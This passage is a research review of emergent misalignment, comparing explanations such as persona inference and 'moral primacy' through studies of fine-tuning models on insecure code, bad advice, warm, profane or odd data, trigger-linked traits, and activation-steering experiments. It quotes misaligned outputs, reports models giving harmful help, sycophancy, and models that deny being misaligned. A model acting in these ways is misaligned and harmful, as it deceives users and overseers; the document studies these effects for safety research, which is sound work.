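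Nadaf contrasts the inference account with an "accumulation" account, in which the model has no general idea of a bad author to draw on. Training on insecure code changes whatever parts of the model help with insecure code. Some of those parts happen to affect other behaviour too, so broad misalignment is a by-product. Unlike the accumulation account, the inference account predicts that the model has a representation of bad character spanning many subjects before fine-tuning.

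### Looking inside the model before fine-tuning

Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. The model wrote an answer, then processed that same answer twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with instructions that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

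Nadaf repeated this with many answers in each of four subject areas, including code and sports. For each area, the four directions that best captured the differences formed a "persona subspace". A subspace contains every combination of its directions, as the floor of a room contains every point reachable by moving north-south and east-west. Each persona subspace has four of the 5,120 dimensions in the model's full activation space.

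The four subspaces were similar, with an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The expected overlap between two random subspaces of this size is 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, which is 657 times smaller. This is strong evidence that the model represents a reckless speaker in partly the same way across subjects before any harmful fine-tuning.

The multiple is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any real similarity is many times chance in a space this large. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles instead of characters, the subspaces overlapped by 0.801, more than 1,000 times chance. Comparing the persona subspaces with the style subspaces is more useful. About 82% of what the persona subspaces have in common lies outside the part the style subspaces share, so most of their similarity is not due to style.

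Nadaf then tested whether the shared subspace affects behaviour. In one experiment, Nadaf removed the subspace from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, so that the model could not use those directions while it learned. In another, Nadaf added it to the original model at increasing strengths, without any fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
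| Harmful fine-tuning, shared subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, shared subspace added in five increasing doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same size caused no misalignment at any dose, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent when the shared subspace was added. The effects are large, and they are more persuasive than earlier results because Nadaf fixed the subspace before examining any misaligned model. A direction found in an already misaligned model may be a consequence of the misalignment rather than its cause.

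Removing the subspace after fine-tuning was much less effective, eliminating only about a third of the misalignment. So the subspace seems necessary for the misalignment to form in this model, but other parts of the model may help express it afterwards.

### What these results leave uncertain

Removing the subspace prevented the broad misalignment, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, which may be why the removal worked. A measure of how well the model had learned that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This measure is not independent, since it comes from the same alignment scores as the main result, but nothing in the experiment shows that the model could have kept the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges that the procedure may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, or even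 any character at all.

Nadaf also fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the educational version, which is the most direct test of whether intent matters. A judge scored 400 answers per run, and rated 1.8% to 5.2% of them misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs. These scores show no sign of the difference that Betley and colleagues had reported, and if anything the educational runs gave more misaligned answers.

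A more sensitive measure did show a difference. Nadaf calculated how the first adjustment in training would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than educational code did for 69% of the groups of test questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two kinds of code shared, and a set of harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. Intent seems to add a little to a much larger push that nobody has explained.

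Nadaf concludes that the results favour the inference account over the accumulation account. They show that a shared representation exists before harmful fine-tuning and that changing it changes behaviour in many areas, which a pure accumulation account would not predict. But the inference account also includes the claim that training examples change this representation because of what they reveal about their author. The comparison between insecure and educational code tests that claim but supports it only weakly.

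The study also used only one model and one method of fine-tuning. The model had already been through assistant training, so the subspace may have come from that rather than from human writing. The subspace overlaps considerably with the direction for the model's usual assistant persona (average cosine similarity 0.565). When Nadaf removed that direction from the subspace and repeated the experiment, misalignment still fell to zero, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. Extracting the subspace from a base model would be a better way to find out where it came from.

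### What "good-versus-evil axis" means

Researchers sometimes describe these findings by saying that a model has a good-versus-evil axis. The phrase can sound like a claim about the model's values, but it has a more limited meaning that experiments can check. It refers to a direction in the model's activations, or a small set of directions, with the following properties:

- It separates good characters from bad ones in many subjects, including subjects that the researchers did not use to find it.
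- Fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples moves the model's activations towards the bad end, even when the test questions are about something else.
- Pushing an untrained model towards the bad end causes harmful answers on many subjects, and an equally large push in a random direction does not.
- Removing the direction, or pushing the other way, prevents or reduces the misalignment.

A good-versus-evil axis is defined mainly by its effects, whereas the evaluation dimension that Osgood found in ratings of words is defined by how much of the variation in those ratings it accounts for.

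The toxic persona feature meets these conditions fairly well in GPT-4o, and so does Nadaf's subspace in Qwen, apart from the doubt about what removing it did to the model. Neither result alone justifies the word "evil", because a direction can only be as specific as the contrast used to find it. Nadaf compared reckless speakers with cautious ones. A reckless adviser might be indifferent to a client's safety, which is a moral failing, or might be bad at judging risks, which is closer to incompetence. A subspace built from this contrast can't separate the two, and the difference between them is what matters for moral primacy.

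The word "axis" also suggests that there is only one. If so, a direction found with one kind of harmful training should also work for the others, but some directions fail to transfer. The training data may differ too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that datasets of bad medical, sports and financial advice cluster closely together but are generally far from insecure code. Nadaf cites work by Su and colleagues that treats emergent misalignment as a change in character rather than in how a model does a task, but such a change could still involve more than one direction.

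## Does moral primacy explain the breadth of emergent misalignment?

According to the moral primacy explanation, models learn from human writing to associate moral traits with one another and with overall goodness. Training a model to do one kind of immoral thing, such as slipping security flaws into a stranger's program, would therefore change its whole character. The evidence so far supports only part of this explanation. Models have a general good-bad axis that affects what they write, but nobody has shown that honesty has extra weight on it.

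The moral primacy explanation also came after emergent misalignment was discovered. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Surprising results are easy to explain in hindsight, so moral primacy needs to predict something that rival explanations don't.

### How a lesson in dishonesty could spread

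Suppose fine-tuning pushes a model 10 units away from "honest". Its position on any other trait then falls by 10 times the cosine similarity between that trait's direction and the honesty direction. The table uses invented similarities for two models. In the honesty-centred model, honesty has a similarity of 0.6 with kindness and 0.5 with competence, while kindness and competence have a similarity of 0.1. In the even model, all three similarities are 0.4, so the average is the same.

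| Model | Lesson | Change in honesty | Change in kindness | Change in competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty-centred | Dishonesty | −10 | −6 | −5 |
| Honesty-centred | Incompetence | −5 | −1 | −10 |
| Even | Dishonesty | −10 | −4 | −4 |
| Even | Incompetence | −4 | −4 | −10 |

Only the honesty-centred model has anything like moral primacy. In that model, a lesson in dishonesty lowers the other two traits by 11 units, while a lesson in incompetence lowers the other two by 6. In the even model, each lesson lowers the other two by 8.

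Because cosine similarity is symmetric, dishonesty lowers competence as much as incompetence lowers honesty, even in the honesty-centred model. If this kind of geometry causes emergent misalignment, moral primacy can only mean that moral traits are closer, on average, to everything else, not that morality affects competence more than competence affects morality.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured similarities between traits in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average similarity among honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) ranged from 0.24 to 0.38, depending on the model. The average similarity between those four traits and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. If honesty is typical of its group, pushing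 one of these models 10 units towards dishonesty would lower each of the other three good traits by about 2 to 4 units and raise sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence by about 2 to 4.5.

Some of this overlap comes from the method. Nghiem and colleagues found each direction by comparing a model's activations under opposite instructions. One instruction for the opposite of power-seeking was to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so the directions for power-seeking and corrigibility were likely to be opposites whatever the model had learned from human writing. They also didn't measure kindness or competence, so their figures can't replace the invented ones in the table.

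### What each explanation predicts

Two broader explanations compete with moral primacy. One is general badness, the idea that a model has only a good-bad axis, so any bad examples make it worse in every respect. The other is the most general form of the inference account, in which a model takes on whatever character the examples suggest, whether that is a liar, a bore or a snob.

| Fine-tuning examples | Moral primacy | General badness | Inference of any character |
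| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest or cruel | Most traits get worse | Most traits get worse | Traits of a liar or a bully appear |
| Incompetent but well-meant | Little change beyond competence | Most traits get worse | Traits of a bungler appear |
| Cold or rude | Little change beyond manner | Most traits get worse | Traits of a cold or rude person appear |
| Odd but harmless | Little change | Little change, unless people dislike the oddity | Traits of someone with such habits appear |

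The explanation in the last column is the hardest to refute, because almost any result fits some character. It makes a firm prediction only if researchers say in advance which character the examples suggest. It is also compatible with moral primacy, since a model might infer more about a character from a lie than from a blunder.

These predictions are about spread from one trait to another. A model that is trained on cruel health advice and then gives cruel career advice has carried one trait to a new subject, which all three explanations allow for. The usual measure, the percentage of misaligned answers, doesn't distinguish spread across traits from spread across subjects. It is also biased towards finding spread from immoral examples, because it mainly counts immoral answers. A model that became hopelessly incompetent on every subject might still give few answers that count as misaligned.

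No published experiment seems to test moral primacy directly. To do so, researchers would fine-tune separate models on the same questions, giving each model answers that were either dishonest, unfriendly or incompetent. Before the fine-tuning, people would rate the sets of answers to check that they were equally bad. Afterward, the researchers would measure honesty, friendliness and competence separately in each model.

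Misbehaviour could also spread for reasons that have little to do with character. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn a harmful task without generalising it, but that the solution that generalises is more stable and more efficient. This could explain why misbehaviour spreads, but not why the efficient solution is stereotypically evil. Similarity to the training prompts also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the prompts that the original model represented as most similar to them tended to get the most evil answers after training.

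### Malicious characters, fabricators and wrong advice

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, came closest to comparing immoral examples with incompetent ones. They took 6,000 questions on each of three subjects (health, careers and car maintenance) and had GPT-5 answer them as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one that flattered the user, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently made up facts. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and, for comparison, on the wrong answers that Wang and colleagues had used.

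Training on evil answers produced substantial misalignment across a varied set of questions, whereas training on wrong answers produced almost none. This isn't a fair test of moral primacy, even though the result looks like what it predicts, because only the evil answers had a flamboyant voice for a model to pick up. When a user described an ankle that hurt after cold showers, the evil assistant relished "the sweet prospect of your body's betrayal" and recommended letting the ankle get worse. The wrong answers also had an unusually weak effect here, given that the same kind of data had made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

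The sycophantic and hallucinating answers make a better comparison, because those characters were as vivid as the evil one. Both traits carried over to new subjects more strongly than evil did. Moral primacy gives no reason to expect this result, although scores for different traits aren't strictly comparable, and earlier safety training probably makes a model more resistant to malice than to flattery.

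Su and colleagues also tested whether training a model to show one bad trait produces others. They trained models on 500 answers that showed a trait, each following a trigger such as a rare word, and 500 ordinary answers without the trigger. The trigger sharply raised the trait it was paired with, while the other two stayed low. If all three traits lay on one good-bad axis, a model that turned evil should also have fabricated facts.

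Ability didn't decline along with morality either. Training on evil answers hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while training on wrong answers lowered their scores without making them malicious. This is evidence against general badness and against the spread from honesty to competence in the invented example. However, MMLU measures what a model can do, which may differ from the competence of the character it portrays, just as a novelist who knows a lot of medicine can write a villain who is a poor doctor.

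One result does suggest that less malicious traits can lead to harmful conduct. The researchers gave each model 100 malicious requests, combined with a prompt that suited its character. The prompt for the sycophantic model, for example, said that any disagreement would count as failure. The table shows how often the models gave usable harmful help.

| Character | Llama, before training | Llama, after training | Qwen, before training | Qwen, after training |
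| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The hallucinating models were almost as easy to exploit as the evil ones. But Su and colleagues don't report how easy it was to exploit the models trained on wrong answers, so fine-tuning on any unusual data might have had some of this effect. Helping with a harmful request is also different from volunteering harm, as Betley and colleagues found with their jailbroken models.

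The prediction that immoral examples have broader effects than incompetent ones therefore has weak support. Evil answers clearly had more effect than wrong ones in this study, but not more than fabricated ones on the measure of spread across subjects. The hallucinating character is also a poor stand-in for incompetence, because GPT-5's instructions called for "a disregard for truth", which is closer to dishonesty than to a lack of skill.

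### Warm, cold and rude models

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a language model rewrite chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. Their definition of warmth follows the older account in psychology and includes trustworthiness. But the training mainly added empathy, informal language, validation and words like "we", so in the terms used here it was training in sociability.

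On questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.

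General badness explains this result poorly. The friendlier models became more willing to agree with false claims, when they should have become more truthful if friendliness and honesty lay on one good-bad axis. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted this from the way people write. Warm people often soften hard truths and tell white lies, so a model that learns to sound warm may learn those habits too. This supports the inference account, because the researchers predicted the warm character's other habits before testing for them.

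This result is also a difficulty for moral primacy, because training in a non-moral trait changed how honest the models were. The change was limited, though. Agreeing with a sad user is far less serious than proposing to enslave humanity, and the unchanged refusals suggest that the models had not become broadly malicious. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), connects its result to emergent misalignment, but it mainly tested accuracy and didn't use the standard questions about ruling the world or making quick money.

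Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to give cold replies. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Cold training therefore did little damage, as moral primacy predicts. But "cold" here meant direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which many people would welcome in an assistant. A stronger test would use replies that were accurate but contemptuous.

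An experiment with swearing comes closer to that. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the author collected a model's answers about Wikipedia topics and had another model add swear words without changing the facts. That model and a third then checked the results for hostility to the reader and other problems, and the author fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 2,000 or so answers that both approved.

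The automatic judge gave many of the new model's answers very low alignment scores, but much of this was a reaction to the profanity. In one answer, which scored 0 out of 100, the model swore at a bored user and then offered to help them out of their rut. The author had already told the judge that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The author read the 75 lowest-scoring answers and considered only 10 clearly malicious and another 2 selfish. In one of the worst, the model asked for help tracking down a woman who had disappeared. A comparison model, fine-tuned on answers without the added swearing, gave no malicious answers.

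The author's main conclusion was that all these answers sounded like someone who swears a lot. The model became coarse on every subject, less coherent and more inclined to radical politics, but only occasionally malicious. The results on coldness and rudeness support moral primacy more than those for any other prediction, since neither cold nor profane examples produced much malice. But the inference account predicts the same results and also explains the shift toward radical politics.

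### Unpopular tastes and crude answers

Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that misaligned models trained on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) tended to prefer unpopular art, music and atmospheres. Woodruff then tried the reverse by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in answer to open questions. The training answers contained nothing harmful, yet the model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the original research on emergent misalignment.

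A control model trained on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, gave notably fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on unpopular ones. Unpopular tastes still had this effect when the training answers were mild and came with long explanations, and the effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B. So the misalignment seems to come from the tastes themselves rather than the habit of having opinions.

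Unpopular tastes are the hardest case for moral primacy, because liking unpopular music is not a moral failing. Yet training on harmful data produces unpopular tastes, and training on unpopular tastes produces harmful answers, as the symmetry of cosine similarity would suggest. Moral primacy could still hold as the weaker claim that immoral training data has a larger effect. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gives misaligned answers about 50% of the time on the eight selected questions, roughly three times the rate for unpopular tastes. But the two experiments used different data and different mixes of questions, and nobody has checked whether insecure code is also three times as objectionable.

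General badness can explain the result if tastes that people dislike fall at the bad end of the scale. The inference account allows a more specific explanation, which a reader suggested in the comments on Woodruff's post. Someone who volunteers an unpopular opinion may be trying to provoke people, and a provocateur might also name Hitler as a dinner guest. The reader proposed training a model on the same tastes expressed with embarrassment, which should mostly eliminate the misalignment if provocation is the cause. Another reader wondered whether the model's answers were evil or just unpopular, and suggested asking it questions whose ethical answer is unpopular.

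*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tests a dataset that seems even less likely to cause misalignment. The author fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 200 correct and harmless answers that all involved excrement, such as advising a farmer to spread manure or a new cat owner to buy a litter box. The author then asked the model the eight standard questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare, but they were more common than in a model trained on ordinary answers to the same training questions. They included hacking into government systems and mixing household cleaning products.

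This is only weak evidence that crudeness spreads. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, commented that even harmless fine-tuning can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. The crude answers were also harder for the model to predict. Its training loss, which measures prediction error, started at about 6 for the crude answers and fell to about 1, but started at about 3 for the ordinary answers. Training on the crude answers therefore changed the model more, regardless of their content.

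Surprise can't fully explain the misalignment, however. Another reader rewrote the crude answers in mystical language, turning the farmer's manure into "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started even higher, at about 7, but the model became less misaligned than the one trained on the plain crude answers. Several readers thought that a model might not fully distinguish being normal from being good, so that any abnormal behaviour moves it a little towards misalignment. This fits the results for popular tastes and secure code, which are normal for an assistant and don't cause much misalignment. The mystical answers are a problem for this idea too, unless mystical language is less abnormal than repeated mentions of excrement.

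A strict version of moral primacy, in which odd but harmless examples cause no misalignment, is therefore false for GPT-4.1. A weaker version, in which immoral examples cause more misalignment than odd but harmless ones, is plausible but untested.

### Which traits move together

If a moral lesson spreads through a model's associations, the traits closest to it should change during fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues trained the four models on insecure code, bad medical advice, compliance with harmful requests or ordinary school mathematics. At intervals during training, they gave each model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activations had moved along each of the seven trait directions.

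A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in these movements. The table shows each trait's weight on that axis. The squared weights add up to 1, so each can serve as that trait's share of the axis.

| Trait | Change during training | Size of weight | Share of axis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | Lower | 0.60 | 36% |
| Helpfulness | Lower | 0.52 | 27% |
| Honesty | Lower | 0.30 | 9% |
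| Power-seeking | Higher | 0.31 | 9% |
| Confidence | Higher | 0.31 | 9% |
| Sycophancy | Higher | 0.21 | 5% |
| Corrigibility | Lower | 0.21 | 4% |

So good traits fall together while bad ones rise. Overlap between the trait directions doesn't fully explain this, because the main axis still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation within each model after a correction for the overlap. A shift in harmlessness alone doesn't seem to explain it either. Such a shift would have changed helpfulness by a fraction of the change in harmlessness equal to their cosine similarity, and no two traits in any of the models had a similarity above 0.64. Helpfulness changed 87% as much as harmlessness, which suggests that training also lowered it in some other way.

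Honesty has a fairly small part in the axis, which is a problem for a theory that gives it a central role. A more serious problem is that, in the Llama and Gemma models, training on correct school mathematics moved the traits in almost exactly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. Solving arithmetic problems isn't immoral, so the axis may partly measure distance from the usual assistant, like the axis Lu and colleagues found when they compared roles.

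Large movements in these traits don't always lead to misalignment either. Nghiem and colleagues trained the models on reckless advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers moved the traits 72% as far as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet the models trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on reckless advice. The two kinds of training differed in the pattern of movement across all seven traits, which the single axis doesn't show.

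The researchers' attempt to detect misalignment from these patterns gives moral primacy more support. They measured models repeatedly during training on datasets they hadn't used to build the detector, and counted a model as dangerous when more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. With the seven traits, the detector missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases. With warmth, humour, formality, verbosity and three other style traits, it missed 36.9%, not much better than the 43.9% for random directions. With honesty alone, it missed 2.8%.

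This fits the idea that emergent misalignment is more closely related to moral traits than to sociable ones. But warmth and humour are the only clearly sociable traits in the comparison set, which doesn't include competence. Nghiem and colleagues don't report how well warmth or harmlessness would do alone, so either might do as well as honesty. They also caution that their detector doesn't identify the cause of misalignment.

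*Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, tested causes. It mapped a wide range of personality traits in models, including the "Big Five" and the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The map stayed almost the same after harmful fine-tuning, so the training apparently moved the model to a different place on it. The moral-primacy explanation requires this stability, because a moral lesson can spread along the old associations only if they survive the training.

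Their next result is harder to reconcile with simple spillover. They studied directions for social valence (how socially good or bad a trait is), including one for "evil". Removing these directions raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, while amplifying them reduced it to less than 3%. If misalignment spread by movement along a good-bad direction, removing that direction should have prevented the spread, as it did when Nadaf removed a persona subspace during training. The model may also use these directions to detect harmful answers, in which case removing them would remove a safeguard. Valence covers friendliness as well as honesty, so these experiments can't show whether the moral part accounts for most of the effect.

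## Evidence against a single good-versus-evil axis

If every kind of harmful training pushed a model towards the bad end of a single axis, a direction found in one misaligned model should also control misalignment in the others. Misaligned models should also misbehave in much the same way, whatever data they were trained on. Several studies from 2026 bear on these predictions, and their results depend a good deal on which datasets the researchers compared.

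### Misalignment fades with distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues asked whether a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which prompts will get evil answers afterwards. They used six open models and four datasets (insecure code, and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports) in 12 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts, then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between that average and the activations for each of 822 test prompts. They took the test prompts from real chatbot conversations, keeping only those to which a model instructed to be evil had given an evil answer. Another model scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were, from 0 to 100.

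In all 12 settings, prompts further from the training data got less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

The correlation of −0.73 was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. Averaging removes much of the noise, so if the relationship is linear, a correlation of about −0.23 among individual prompts would be enough to produce it. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation between prompts. In the three advice datasets, but not in insecure code, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

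The result rules out a uniform shift towards evil, but it is consistent with a single axis. In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, two vectors, *a* and *b*, define the whole change to a layer. The change moves a prompt's activation *x* by (*a* · *x*)*b*, where *a* · *x* is the sum of the products of matching entries. Every activation moves along *b*, but one that resembles *a* moves much further. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with a change of this form in *An Emergent Mirage*. So a model could have one good-bad axis and still misbehave mostly on prompts that resemble its training data.

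Li and colleagues also compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models given either an instruction to be evil or eight evil answers to imitate. On 2,000 unfiltered prompts, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. The models told to be evil had the highest evil scores, so a lack of evil answers doesn't explain their near-zero average correlation. Their individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69.

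They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. But the same difference could appear even if it were one.

An instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, so its effect has no reason to weaken as prompts become less like a set of coding examples. A persona that a model learned while writing code could appear most readily in similar contexts and still be a persona. Dubiński and colleagues found something like this when they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models looked aligned on the standard questions but still occasionally misbehaved when a prompt resembled the insecure code data.

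Another result is harder to reconcile with a fixed evil character. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, the meaning hardly changed, but the evil scores varied widely, with an average spread of between 51.5 and 74.1 points depending on the model. A model with one fixed character should not behave like this, though one that switches easily between an ordinary persona and a malicious one could.

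### Directions that agree and directions that don't

The best evidence for a single axis comes from comparing misaligned models. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several models by taking differences between average activations. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, and one model's direction could suppress misalignment in another.

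Nadaf found the same kind of agreement in three published models, trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means that fine-tuning moved the models' activations in identical directions. Random changes of similar size scored 0.11.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts rather than shared directions. They trained three versions of a small Qwen model, each on one of the same three kinds of advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another, by how far each head moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. They then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's.

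| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, but the selected heads did better than all ten random sets in every version.

All of this agreement is between models trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues extracted directions the same way Soligo and colleagues did, but included models trained on other kinds of data.

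| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

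The medical and financial directions point almost the same way, while the medical and insecure-code directions are almost at right angles. In the Qwen results, the direction for dangerous medical advice was closer to the one for liking unpopular music than to the one for the same advice written as code. This fits poorly with moral primacy, because the directions seem to depend on format at least as much as on moral content.

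Two directions can still have something in common when their similarity is near zero. Suppose the first number in a direction stands for badness and the second for format, and that the advice direction is (3, 3) and the code direction is (3, −3). Both contain the same amount of badness, but their cosine similarity is zero because the products, 9 and −9, cancel. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that training on insecure code makes answers more code-like as well as more harmful, so a direction from such a model could easily mix the two.

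Li and colleagues therefore also tested how removing the directions changes a model's answers. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

This is strong evidence against a direction whose removal fixes every model, but weaker evidence that the code direction is unrelated to misalignment in the medical model. Removing a direction sets the model's position along it to zero, which is not always an improvement. If the medical model was at −3 on the code direction, with positive numbers meaning worse, removal would have moved it 3 units towards the bad end. The test also covered only one model at one layer and did not include a random direction for comparison.

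### What the advice datasets have in common

To isolate the effect of format, Li and colleagues rewrote some datasets without changing their content. For example, they turned a question about music into a request for a function called "preferred_music_style", which returned a preference for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned insecure code into bad programming advice. The advice versions caused more misalignment than the code versions, and using code instead of text cut the rate by 52.5% on average.

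The inference account can explain some of this, since someone who tells a worried patient to do something dangerous reveals more about their character than someone who writes a function that returns the wrong value. But a simpler explanation is that the test questions are mostly requests for advice or opinions, so advice data resembles them more than code data does.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject of a prompt separately from its task. They trained a separate model on harmful answers for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring,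 perhaps because both involve telling a user what to do.

This largely reconciles the conflicting results. The studies that found a common direction compared medical, financial and sports advice, so they varied the subject, which matters less than the task. Completing code is a different task from giving advice. Researchers also made the three advice datasets in the same way, with AI-written answers, so some of the agreement may come from a common style.

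Nadaf's results fit this too. When he trained a model on bad financial and sports advice together, its preference for misaligned answers rose more than when he merged two models trained separately. The two pairs that included code showed no such gain. But in the persona subspaces from before any harmful fine-tuning, about 89% of the code subspace lay within the part that all the subjects shared, close to the 94% for sports. So there may be a common representation of bad character, even if training on insecure code uses it less than training on bad advice does.

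Differences in format can mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The safe advice seemed to protect the model from the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Nadaf replies that this flaw was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues had produced, not in the datasets that earlier studies used.

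### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Format can't explain everything, because some models trained on bad advice behave more like models trained on insecure code. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a Qwen model separately on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI system or of a misaligned one fit it better. They also asked 350 questions ten times each and recorded how many questions got at least one harmful answer.

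| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were as harmful as any, but always described themselves as aligned. When the researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give, these models also tended to choose the alternative over their own harmful answers. The insecure-code model chose its harmful answers only 14% of the time and its harmless ones 97%, while the financial model chose its harmful answers 99% of the time.

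If models had a single good-versus-evil axis, a model that behaves worse should also describe itself as worse. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues report that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-description were nearly at right angles in every model, so training can change one without much changing the other. However, a classifier that recognised harmful behaviour in one model's activations also worked well on the others, which suggests that all six models, including the one trained on insecure code, share some representation of harm.

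Under the inference account, the denials could occur because secretly inserting a security flaw suggests a deceiver, who would naturally claim to be trustworthy, whereas urging someone to gamble their savings suggests someone openly reckless. Dimakis found that people also distinguish manipulators from other kinds of bad people. But nobody seems to have predicted which datasets would produce which kind of character, and legal advice is not obviously more secretive than medical advice.

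Researchers also find differences between misaligned models when they measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans, in each of the 104 resulting models. They expressed each increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase. For example, if a model's rate of deception rose from 60% to 77%, the increase would be 17 of a possible 40 percentage points, or about 0.43.

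The misalignment rate on the eight standard questions predicted the average increase well (a correlation of 0.84), but left 40.5% of the variation in individual behaviours unexplained. When two models had identical rates, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance would produce. A general axis therefore accounts for more than half of the differences between these models, but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

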